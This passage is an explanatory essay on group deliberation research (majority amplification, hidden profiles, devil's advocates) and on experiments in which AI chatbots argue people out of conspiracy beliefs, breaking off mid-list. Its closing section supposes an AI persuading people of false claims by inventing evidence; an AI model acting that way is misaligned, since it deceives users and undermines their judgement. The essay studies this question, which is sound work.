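*Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) shows that majority rule alone can amplify a preference. If 60% of individuals prefer an option and groups of 11 decide by majority, about 75% of the groups will choose it. In the 1992 presidential election, Bill Clinton beat George Bush by 6 percentage points among voters but by 37 points in the electoral college, because most states give all their electors to the winner.

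The same process can increase or reduce a bias, which Kerr and colleagues define as a systematic departure from a standard of good judgment. For example, gossip that jurors should ignore might make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to convict. The table shows what happens if juries of 11 follow the initial majority.

| | Individual jurors, without and with the gossip | Juries, without and with the gossip | Bias in juries |
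| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced evidence | 45% and 55% convict | 36.7% and 63.3% convict | 26.6 points |
| Weak evidence | 5% and 15% convict | under 0.1% and 0.3% convict | 0.3 points |

When the evidence is balanced, a small bias is often enough to change which side has the majority. When the evidence is weak, nearly every jury has a majority for acquittal with or without the gossip, so the bias has almost no effect on the verdicts, even though the jurors are as biased as before.

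Kerr and colleagues use this to reinterpret a well-known case in which deliberation reduced bias. In a 1978 experiment by Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller, mock jurors watched a reenacted trial for attempted manslaughter in which either the defense attorney or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, they judged the defendant guiltier if his own attorney had been obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in juries of 12, this difference had disappeared. Kaplan proposed that jurors mostly discuss evidence, which then outweighs their irrelevant impressions. But the evidence in the trial was either strong or weak, and in such cases majority influence alone would also shrink the bias.

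The two explanations differ on balanced cases, where Kaplan expects discussion to help and the majority model predicts that it will do harm. In a study by MacCoun with juries of four, individual jurors were 12 percentage points more likely to convict an unattractive defendant than an attractive one. For juries the difference was 18 points, as the majority model predicts.

Groups can also make a bias worse because the wrong answer sounds better. People commit the conjunction error when they judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, for instance that a match is more likely to be "cancelled because of rain" than to be cancelled at all. Kerr and colleagues reproduce results from groups of four studied by Scott Tindale and others:

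| Members who were right beforehand | Discussions | Groups that avoided the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 16 | 63% |
| 3 | 65 | 42% |
| 2 | 166 | 31% |
| 1 | 189 | 27% |
| 0 | 131 | 10% |

By these figures, individuals made the error 66% of the time across all 567 discussions, and groups made it 73% of the time. A majority rule can't explain the higher group rate, because groups usually made the error even when three of their four members had been right. The members seem to have shared an idea of what makes a description plausible, and it favored the wrong answer.

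This is awkward for the argumentative theory. The conjunction provably can't be more likely, and in most of these groups somebody had the right answer and somebody else disagreed. Yet a lone member who was right won over the group only about a quarter of the time, compared with nearly always on the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick. Like the children with the stamp puzzle, those who failed may have been unable to show why the tempting answer was wrong.

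Neither pattern holds for biases in general. Kerr and colleagues found fewer than 30 studies that compared individuals with groups. These covered 15 kinds of bias, seven of which had only one study each. Amplification was the most common result, but not by enough to call it the rule.

### Does the argumentative theory predict polarization?

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Mercier and Landemore use the argumentative theory to explain polarization. According to the theory, people who agree add reasons for their shared opinion without checking those reasons. Their reasons only partly overlap, so each person hears new ones.

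Mercier and Landemore did not predict polarization in the ordinary sense, because psychologists had known about it for decades and Vinokur and Burnstein had shown in 1978 that discussion has the opposite effect on evenly divided groups. Their explanation follows from claims the theory makes for other reasons, so it isn't an ad hoc addition. But the older account explains the same two results by assuming only a lopsided pool of arguments.

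The newer theory adds the claim that people stop checking each other's arguments when they agree. If that is right, weak arguments should move a like-minded group almost as far as strong ones, while a mixed group should respond mainly to the strong ones. Researchers could test this by giving some members prepared arguments of known quality. If quality mattered equally in both kinds of group, the one-sided pool of arguments would be enough to explain why like-minded groups become more extreme.

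The theory has an advantage in explaining why people also become more extreme without a group. Mercier and Landemore cite experiments in which people who thought about something alone often developed more extreme attitudes. They heard no new arguments from others and had nobody to compare themselves with, but they could keep producing reasons for their own side. The theory also fits the finding that people become more extreme by repeating their own views.

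The argumentative theory has more trouble explaining why like-minded people talk about politics at all. Mercier and Landemore say that such groups should have little motive to argue, and suggest that something outside the group usually prompts them to, such as a psychologist's instructions or a judge who wants a verdict. Yet friends who agree often discuss politics without being asked. Rival accounts in which people argue to gain status or show loyalty explain this more easily.

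The theory could also become true by definition. Mercier and Landemore define deliberation as an exchange of arguments between at least two opinions, so a group whose members already agree and then become more extreme has not deliberated, and its polarization can't count as a failure of deliberation. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring members' opinions before the discussion. If members of a mixed group then listened to each other and both sides still became more extreme, that would be evidence against the theory.

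### Why deliberative polls turn out differently

A deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, surveys a varied sample of citizens before and after they read balanced briefing materials and discuss the issues in small, moderated groups. Sunstein (2000) accepts that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarize. Mercier and Landemore cite polls in which participants' opinions moved closer together, and report good results even among Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland.

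The best-known American example is *America in One Room*, which brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss five major issues. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that the participants' policy views and feelings about the other party became much less polarized, compared with a control group that did not take part. "Polarized" here has its everyday meaning of a divide between Democrats and Republicans.

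Sunstein credits the setting, in which organizers present materials with competing claims of fact and value on each issue. In the councillors example, these materials would supply the five missing arguments. But reading them does not seem to be enough. In the polls that Mercier and Landemore review, people who received the same information without joining the discussions changed their views much less or not at all. Mercier and Landemore concede that these comparisons show only that discussion changes opinions, not that it improves them, and that people expecting a debate may also read more carefully.

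Who people talk to seems to matter a great deal. In a Danish study by Kasper Hansen, participants received new information about a political issue. When they discussed it with family and friends, they learned more facts that supported their original position. During a deliberative weekend with people who disagreed, they learned more facts that supported the other side. In an experiment by Vinokur and Burnstein designed around the mix of opinions, students moved towards each other.

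The moderators' contribution is harder to judge. The Colorado groups differed from a deliberative poll in membership, materials and the time they had, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one feature. A moderator can make sure a minority gets to speak, which should matter most when there are only one or two dissenters.

Mercier and Landemore suggest that groups without a moderator vote before the discussion. If everyone already agrees, the group can skip the discussion or appoint a devil's advocate. A vote would not reveal every shared bias, though. Jurors evenly divided over a verdict may all have heard the same gossip, and people who disagree about a forecast may all find the more detailed story more convincing.

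## What happens when no answer can be shown to be right, or the facts are unevenly held?

On the problem about Paul, Linda and Patrick, one member with a proof usually persuades the whole group. When the right answer is harder to prove, a member who has it needs support. Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues found that on vocabulary and general-knowledge questions, a group usually adopts the right answer only if at least two members have it, which they called "truth-supported wins". Someone who knows an obscure word can't prove its meaning to the others, but her claim becomes more credible if a second person remembers the same meaning. The need for support might also explain why the groups that Laughlin and his colleagues asked to discover rules did only as well as the second-best individual.

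On judgmental tasks, where no answer can be shown to be right, the option with the most initial support usually prevails. Suppose each of five members independently has a 40% chance of being right. At least one is right 92% of the time, at least two are right 66% of the time, and three or more are right only 32% of the time. The group therefore does better than a single member if one or two correct members are enough for it to adopt the right answer, but worse if it follows the majority.

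Majorities do well when most people are right to begin with. Burdea and Woon (2025) describe the Condorcet jury theorem, which states that a majority of such people is more likely to be right than any one of them, and almost certain to be right if the group is large enough.

### Juries and the first ballot

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 American criminal juries. When the first ballot was split but had a majority, the jury reached the majority's verdict about nine times in ten. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth, interviewed in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, sees "the enormous power of the majority" in this pattern.

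That pattern doesn't show that jurors gave in to the majority. Strong evidence may convince eight jurors during the trial and the other four during the deliberation. A larger faction also has more people to think of arguments, and some juries talk before they vote.

In a 1987 experiment with mock juries in a civil case, Martin Kaplan and Charles Miller tried to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of how many jurors held a view. Some juries set compensation for the victim's losses, which they could base on facts such as medical costs. Others set punitive damages, which are more a matter of judgment. The juries setting compensation relied mainly on facts and arguments, while those setting punitive damages relied more on stating their preferences and urging each other to agree, especially when the verdict had to be unanimous.

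A jury can also start with a unanimous opinion that its combined knowledge contradicts. In an example from Meyen and colleagues, three people all know the same two facts that incriminate a suspect, and each also knows one fact pointing to innocence that the others don't. Each leans towards guilt, two facts to one, but together they know three facts for innocence and two for guilt. Real jurors all hear the same trial, so this would happen only if they noticed or remembered different things. It happens more easily on committees, whose members often bring different information.

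### Hidden profiles

Suppose three committee members are choosing between candidates A and B. There are seven facts in favor of A and four in favor of B, all equally important. The members know them as follows:

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Preference before discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | A1, A2, A3 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B |
| Y | A1, A4, A5 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B |
| Z | A1, A6, A7 | B1, B2, B3, B4 | B |
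| All three together | A1 to A7 | B1 to B4 | A |

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows. If they voted immediately, they would all choose B. If they mention everything they all know plus three of the six facts that are each known to only one member, the candidates are tied at four facts each. A leads only once a fourth such fact is mentioned.

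The example is simplified from an experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which groups of four students had to pick the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C each had four strengths, four weaknesses and more neutral traits than A. In 18 groups, every member read the full descriptions. In the other 38, each member read all of A's weaknesses but only two of his strengths, although the group together had all eight. The researchers warned everyone that the other members might have different information.

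Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A, compared with only 18% of the partly informed groups. When the descriptions favored candidate B, discussion raised members' support for B from 61% to 75%. Across both kinds of group, 31 started with a majority for one candidate, and 30 of these chose that candidate. All seven partly informed groups that chose A had at least two members who preferred him from the start.

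Stasser and Titus call A the best candidate only in the sense that the facts favor him. A third of the students who read all the facts preferred someone else, so the groups' failure might reflect differences in taste. To rule this out, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave each trait a numerical rating and paid people for choosing the candidate with the highest total. Groups still chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

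*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were scattered among members (a "hidden profile") than when everyone had all of them. A group that succeeds 83% of the time with all the facts would succeed 10% of the time with scattered facts if "eight times" compares probabilities, or 38% if it compares odds.

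Most of this research used students, but experienced decision-makers do no better. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave groups of three board members from Dutch non-profit organizations a hidden profile with three candidates. Of the 42 groups that reached a decision, eight (19%) chose the best candidate, fewer than the third expected by chance. The groups' average confidence was 5 out of 7, and those that chose wrongly were just as confident as those that chose well.

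### Why the facts stay hidden

Stasser and Titus offer two explanations. The first is that a fact everyone knows has more chances to come up. Suppose each member of the committee has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact all three know then comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a fact only one knows comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group hears 2.5 facts for A and 2.6 for B, although there are seven facts for A and four for B.

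Second, people mostly mention facts that support what they already prefer. If the members, who all favor B, have a 40% chance of mentioning a fact for B and a 20% chance of mentioning a fact for A, the group hears on average 3.1 facts for B and 1.7 for A. Collins, in *Group deliberation*, cites a study of more than 500 mock jury trials in which researchers never saw anyone volunteer information against their own preferred outcome.

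This second explanation shows a weakness in the division of labor that Mercier and Sperber describe, which works only if someone argues for each side. In a hidden profile, the people who know the best arguments for A want B, so nobody has a motive to make those arguments. The group may choose the wrong candidate even if it fairly judges every argument it hears.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that everyone knew, but only how much they discussed facts that only some members knew affected how well they decided. So repeating common knowledge may do little harm in itself. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, likewise conclude that the main obstacle is how little information groups pool, rather than their preference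 for shared facts. Longer meetings don't necessarily help, since the British Psychological Society reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies in which groups that talked more tended to share less of what only some members knew.

Even sharing all the information might not lead a group to the best choice. Research cited in *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people stick to a mistaken first preference even without a group influencing them. They may also have forgotten the facts that would change their minds, and Lightle and colleagues stress that people can share only what they remember. In many of these experiments, including the one with board members, the researchers collected the information sheets before the discussion, whereas a real committee can keep its notes during the discussion. When people listed and organized all the information about the options, they were better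 at identifying both the best and the worst one.

### Real disagreement

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they distributed the facts in a way meant to split the members between B and C. These groups chose A no more often than groups whose facts all favored B (12% compared with 24%, a difference that could be due to chance). But the distribution of facts only loosely influenced members' preferences, and some of the groups may not have been split.

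In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) had groups of three choose the best of four applicants for a job as an airline pilot. They first asked people which applicant they preferred, then formed groups whose members agreed or disagreed.

| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
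| Scattered facts, all preferred the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Scattered facts, members disagreed and none preferred the best | 46 | 26% |
| Scattered facts, members disagreed and one preferred the best | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement helped even when every member favored a wrong applicant. On average, the groups that disagreed mentioned 71% of the available information and talked for 26 minutes, compared with 54% and 15 minutes for those that agreed. One group that agreed stopped once its members found that their preferences matched. This fits the argumentative theory's claim that people check each other's reasons when they disagree. But with four applicants, picking at random would be right 25% of the time, so disagreement among people who were all wrong only raised their groups to chance. Groups gained more from having a member who wanted to argue for the best applicant.

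Such a member made much less difference on the Dutch boards. When one of the three members preferred the best candidate, only two of 16 groups chose that candidate. When two did, five of seven groups chose the best candidate, though those two were also a majority. In seven of the groups, each member preferred a different candidate, so one must have preferred the best, but none of these groups chose that candidate.

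The instructions may explain much of the difference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that each of them had some unique information, and let them talk for up to 45 minutes. Coffeng and colleagues did not tell the board members that their information differed, and allowed them only 15 minutes. A person who assumes that everyone has read the same sheet will probably put a colleague's odd preference down to taste instead of asking what the colleague knows.

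Knowing each other may help group members ask for information they lack. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when different members had different clues. The strangers tended to combine their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information.

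### Can someone pretend to disagree?

A group with no dissenter can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favored option. Nemeth doubts that this works as well as real dissent, because the others can't really argue with someone who is only pretending. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive, and read messages written by the researchers that seemed to come from three other people. In one version, all three agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In the other two versions, one of the three argued for a high amount, in one case out of conviction and in the other, with the same arguments, because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

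Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mostly prompted them to find more reasons for their original view, while the sincere dissenter made them think more broadly. In a later experiment, people also came up with more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing a devil's advocate, even when they knew the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. But these experiments measured thoughts and ideas, and a group with more ideas does not always choose a better option.

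Experiments that measured decisions have given mixed results. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate decided better than groups that talked freely, but also had more personal conflict. The researchers warn that the benefit may be smaller when the profile is harder to uncover. Coffeng and colleagues consider the sample of 25 groups too small for firm conclusions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had members advocate for the options. The groups discussed more facts but, according to Coffeng and colleagues, did not decide better.

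Coffeng and colleagues tried a similar procedure, in which each board member drew a card and presented the candidate on it. Other groups filled in a table of every candidate's pros and cons. Three of the 21 groups that used either procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 that used neither. The only clear benefit was that members felt they had weighed the pros and cons more thoroughly. So a devil's advocate is probably worth trying when everyone agrees, but a group that can include people who actually disagree should prefer them to a devil's advocate.

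### What counts as a better answer to a moral question?

Researchers can count the facts in a hidden profile to decide which option is best, but they can't decide that way whether a country should raise the retirement age. Mercier and Landemore list several standards political theorists use to judge deliberation, including greater respect between participants, consensus, more coherent beliefs and the quality of the outcome. They concentrate on the last, and assume only that some answers to political questions are better than others. They accept that nobody may know for certain whether the Iraq War was the right decision, and suggest using indicators such as economic growth or unemployment to judge government policies. But choosing an indicator involves a value judgment, and someone who cares more about equality than growth won't accept growth as the measure.

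Factual errors are the easiest to check. In a 1989 experiment by Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry, cited by Mercier and Landemore, people estimated figures for the leading causes of death in the United States, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate than individuals, and nearly a third of the groups outperformed their most accurate member. A citizen who knows what people die of can argue better about health policy, but she can't work out from that alone how much a year of life is worth.

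Consistency is another standard that doesn't require a known right answer. People often support a policy under one description and oppose it under another, and at least one of those judgments must be mistaken. Mercier and Landemore cite research that found people were less easily swayed by such wording after hearing or joining a debate between the two descriptions. But a contradiction rarely shows which belief to give up. Someone who thinks that everyone should retire at the same age, and also that builders should retire earlier, can become consistent by dropping either view.

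People may also come to hold their opinions for better reasons. In several studies that Mercier and Landemore review, exposure to disagreement made people better at giving reasons for views they did not share. However, a person who understands both sides better can still choose the worse one.

On the sceptical reading, discussion of moral questions mostly turns an initial majority into a consensus. Nobody can demonstrate that one value matters more than another, so the majority view prevails, and members leave more confident than they should be, as the Dutch board members did. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, whom Mercier and Landemore quote, concludes that research on deliberation is on the whole "mixed or inconclusive". For political questions without a known answer, Mercier and Landemore's own favorable evidence rests largely on observers, including experts, who found citizens'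 conclusions convincing, possibly because they already agreed with them.

On a hopeful reading, few moral disputes are about values alone. People who disagree about the retirement age usually also disagree about how long people live, who can keep working and what pensions cost. Arguments can correct mistakes about all of these. Mercier and Landemore think results from logic puzzles partly carry over to such questions. Even someone who denies that moral questions have right answers can accept that discussion may remove factual errors and contradictions.

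Researchers could test the two readings by forming groups with opposite majorities on the same question and giving everyone the same information. If members follow the majority, the groups should end up on opposite sides. If members are persuaded by reasons, the groups should move towards each other, although they could still converge on a mistake that most people share.

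## Do people weigh an AI's arguments on their merits?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers to almost any question. Someone who changes their mind after arguing with a chatbot may have judged its argument to be good. They may also have assumed that a source with so much information is probably right.

People who weigh an AI's arguments should respond more to sound ones than to poor ones, and hardly at all to a bare assertion. Any change of mind should outlast the conversation, and they should be able to explain it. If the argument was about a puzzle, they should also be able to solve a similar one alone. A lasting change is one of the weaker signs that someone weighed the reasons, because many people still believe things they accepted on a teacher's word decades ago.

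### Arguing about conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested an AI's arguments on people who believed conspiracy theories. Many psychologists expected such people to ignore evidence because the theories satisfied needs such as control or certainty. American participants described a theory they believed, often about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and gave their reasons. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of written messages with the model, which took about eight minutes. The model argued against the theory with some participants, addressing their particular reasons, and discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, with the rest.

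Belief fell further among people who discussed their theory than among the others, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In both experiments, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. In the first, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, so most still leaned towards the theory but were less sure of it.

These figures come from the original paper, and in 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern about it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the paper's screening rules did not match those used in the analysis, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The team's corrected archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), has complete before-and-after ratings from 2,044 believers and still reports a drop in belief of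 about 20% that lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

The team contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return to the old belief. About one in seven did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. If people had only been humoring the researchers, the change would probably have faded.

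Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 3 points. Some participants may have learned a general lesson, such as that large secrets are hard to keep. Others may just have become wary of such theories after seeing a knowledgeable source debunk one.

A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims from sample conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a theory that is in fact true, such as the one about the CIA's MK Ultra program, and their belief did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence that people can tell good arguments from bad ones, because there were so few of these participants that the estimate ranges from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, and the model may have offered little argument against a true theory. A better test is to have a model argue for false claims too,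 as other researchers have since done.

### What happens without the facts

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the procedure and changed one feature at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 with 1,290 people, and the second used GPT-5.2 with 903.

| Version of the conversation | Model | Average fall in belief (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
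| The model aims to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its answers short | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| The model avoids evidence and reasoned argument | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| A single message replaces the conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
| The conversation is about something else | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

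Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version the model still said that the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think about the victims of September 11. It tried as hard to build rapport as in the standard version. When the model aimed only to inform or kept its answers short, it tried much less to build rapport, yet belief fell just as far. Warmth and apparent neutrality don't seem necessary, though they may help a little, since the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points.

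These results count against the idea that people gave up a belief just because an AI told them it was false. If they had, the version without evidence should have worked too. The experimenters' word alone did persuade many people on the Linda problem, but those people had presumably not held the wrong answer for years.

A single message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Participants had already explained their reasons, so the message could answer their main objections in advance. The result can therefore still fit the argumentative theory, even though Mercier holds that discussion persuades people by letting them raise objections and hear replies.

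A model can tailor its arguments to each person, which a standard leaflet can't do. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 Americans, run days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024. Conversations with a model reduced conspiracy beliefs more than the comparison conditions did (*d* = 0.38). Because those conditions included both a fact sheet and conversations about an irrelevant topic, the figure doesn't show how much the tailoring added. The approach has also worked on prejudice. Rand reports in *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced antisemitic conspiracy beliefs among 1,224 Americans who held them.

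### Facts that people can't check

The removal test doesn't rule out a subtler kind of deference, in which people may trust the model because its facts make it look knowledgeable. Removing the facts takes away both the evidence and this appearance of knowledge. People can look at a photograph to check that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge, but most have to take the model's word for how hot the steel became in the World Trade Center.

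The 2026 study sorted the models' claims by type. In the GPT-4 experiment, 47% were specific factual claims like these. Only 4% were inferences, such as the claim that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for more than 50 years. With GPT-5.2, the shares were 37% and 16%. Participants may have judged correctly that the facts, if true, would refute their theory, but trusted the model that the facts were true. In Harrell's terms, they would then have evaluated the argument's structure and taken much of its content on trust.

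Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that belief fell further among people who trusted AI more, by an extra 2.1 points for each point of trust on a seven-point scale. But even people with low trust (one standard deviation below the average) lowered their belief by nearly 11 points more than the comparison group.

In the same study, people whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts, evidence and logic when asked what they found persuasive, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise. This is weak evidence that they had weighed the arguments, because people don't always know or admit that they deferred to someone. On the Linda problem, those who accepted the experimenters' word mostly made up arguments instead of saying so. A better test would be to ask people to write out the argument that persuaded them, ideally two months later, and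 see whether it convinces anyone else.

The results also challenge the idea that people hold conspiracy beliefs mainly to show loyalty. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with an unrelated one. Costello and colleagues cite Mercier among the writers who treat conspiracy beliefs as social signals. If they read him correctly, their findings fit his theory of reasoning better than his view of conspiracy beliefs.

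None of these experiments compared sound arguments with poor ones that were equally detailed. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), offers a clue. In August 2025, BIT gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of decisions, some with advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, they chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 and a bundle of print and online for $125. Half also saw a pointless third option, print alone for $125, which worked like the extra beer in Simonson's experiment.

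Adding the third option made the bundle more popular among people who had to message the AI before answering, but not among people without AI advice. BIT's trials suggest a reason. With two options, the model could describe the expensive one as a pricing trick, but with three, it could correctly explain that the print-only offer pushes people towards the bundle and then recommend the bundle as the most logical choice. People apparently followed advice that contradicted its own explanation. In their defense, each person saw only one version of the question, and the bundle is a reasonable purchase for someone who wants the print edition.

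### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

Researchers can also keep the argument the same and change its apparent author. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. They told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Of those who expected an expert, 45% later referred to a human being and 21% suspected an AI.

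This shows that the effect doesn't depend on people thinking they are talking to an AI. But people might defer to an expert as readily as to a well-informed machine, so the result doesn't rule out deference.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used human labels that carried less authority. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, 554 of whom remained in the analysis. Some knowingly debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with an AI, Claude Sonnet 4. Others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, but the same model wrote the replies under the same instructions. Belief fell by 7 points with the AI label and by about 13 with the human one. The researchers had expected the opposite because earlier work suggested that people see machines as neutral,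 but these participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

The real difference may be smaller. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which left about 180 in that condition. The excluded people may have been harder to persuade. If none of them had changed their minds, including them would reduce the average fall from 13 points to about 9.

If the difference is real, it doesn't easily fit Mercier and Sperber's prediction that, with equal effort, people will judge an argument the same way whoever makes it. But an argument about a vaccine relies on facts that most people can't check, so it is reasonable to care who supplies those facts.

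On policy issues, labels seem to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as paying college athletes. The messages moved people's views by 9.7 points on average. Labeling the message as written by an expert AI or by a human policy expert, or leaving it unlabeled, made no significant difference, although older people responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. The results reflect attitudes in 2024, and the researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people had strong opinions.

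*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes other experiments, by Ji and Zhang, in which an "AI-written" label did make messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people also find a model less persuasive when they think it is politically biased. Together with the ratings of neutrality in the COVID-19 experiment, these results suggest that people care more about whether a source is impartial than about whether it is an AI.

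Labels have a clearer effect with images. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated pictures reduced belief in what the pictures implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This response is reasonable because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it, whereas an argument's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it.

### Solving the next problem alone

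After discussing the Linda problem, many of the Swiss students could solve a new one on their own. People show less sign of such learning when they get help from an AI. In another of BIT's scenarios, people imagined that they had paid for a hotel meeting room and then heard of a better room for free. The payment is lost either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice. But without AI advice, people who imagined paying $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than those who imagined paying $30. The gap was 16 points among people who had to message the AI.

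Later, participants decided without the AI whether to see a film with terrible reviews, and some were told to suppose they had already bought a ticket. The groups that had used the AI showed no less of this bias than the group that had not, including people whose AI was instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. However, 65% to 70% of the people who had to message the AI finished the experiment, compared with 94% of those without it, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

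In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 American graduates used logical clues to put six objects in order. In the middle part of the experiment, one group could spend a few points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object, a second group needed more points for this help, and a third had no help. When everyone later worked alone, the first group had improved by 1.3 correctly placed objects a minute, the second by 1.7 and the third by 2.0, though the evidence for these differences is weak. All three groups were about equally accurate, but the first took longer. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help tended to improve more.

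This simulated AI gave no reasons, so the experiment shows what people learn from answers, not from arguments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) used GPT-5, which can explain its answers, and found that AI help made people less persistent and less successful once it was gone. In one experiment, 104 people could consult GPT-5 on five reading problems before doing three more without it, while 97 others never had AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found no clear harm or benefit. People who had used an AI in a game later scored 0.25 discs more than others when playing alone, a difference that could easily be chance, but they rated their own success higher.

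The way an AI helps people assess a claim may affect how well they judge later claims alone. MIT Media Lab describes research in which people used an AI to assess news items. They tended to do worse alone afterwards if the AI had given the answer immediately or mainly presented facts for them to accept, and better if it had asked questions and guided them through the reasoning. The AI's approach may not be the cause, since people who wanted to learn may have had more of the guided conversations. But if it is the cause, the kind of message that worked best against conspiracy theories may do little to help people judge the next claim alone.

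A direct test would use the Linda problem. An AI would give some people only the answer and others the proof, and everyone would then try the dog-owner puzzle on their own. If people weigh the proof, those who read it should do much better on the new puzzle than those who saw only the answer. If both groups accept the AI's answer but neither can solve the new puzzle, they are probably deferring to the AI.

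## Can an AI persuade people of false claims as well as true ones?

If people judge arguments well, even a skilled speaker should find it harder to convince them of a false claim than of a true one. The truth advantage is how much further people move towards a true claim than towards a false one when equally skilled speakers argue for each. It can be negative, because a speaker willing to lie can invent whatever evidence would convince people most.

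On the Linda problem, the truth advantage was 39 percentage points, since 39% of people gave up the usual wrong answer after reading an argument against it and nobody gave up the right one. But no skilled advocate argued for the wrong answer, and readers could check every step of the proof by thinking it through. They can't work out that way whether a leaked memo exists or how hot a fire burned. An AI can make dozens of such claims in a few minutes, so people's success on puzzles doesn't show that they can resist an AI's false claims.

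### What protects listeners in conversation

Several features of ordinary conversation make epistemic vigilance easier, and a private chat with an AI may lack them:

- Speakers have a reputation to lose. A man who lies about the ford may need the other traveller's help tomorrow. A chatbot has no such worry, though the company behind it may lose customers.
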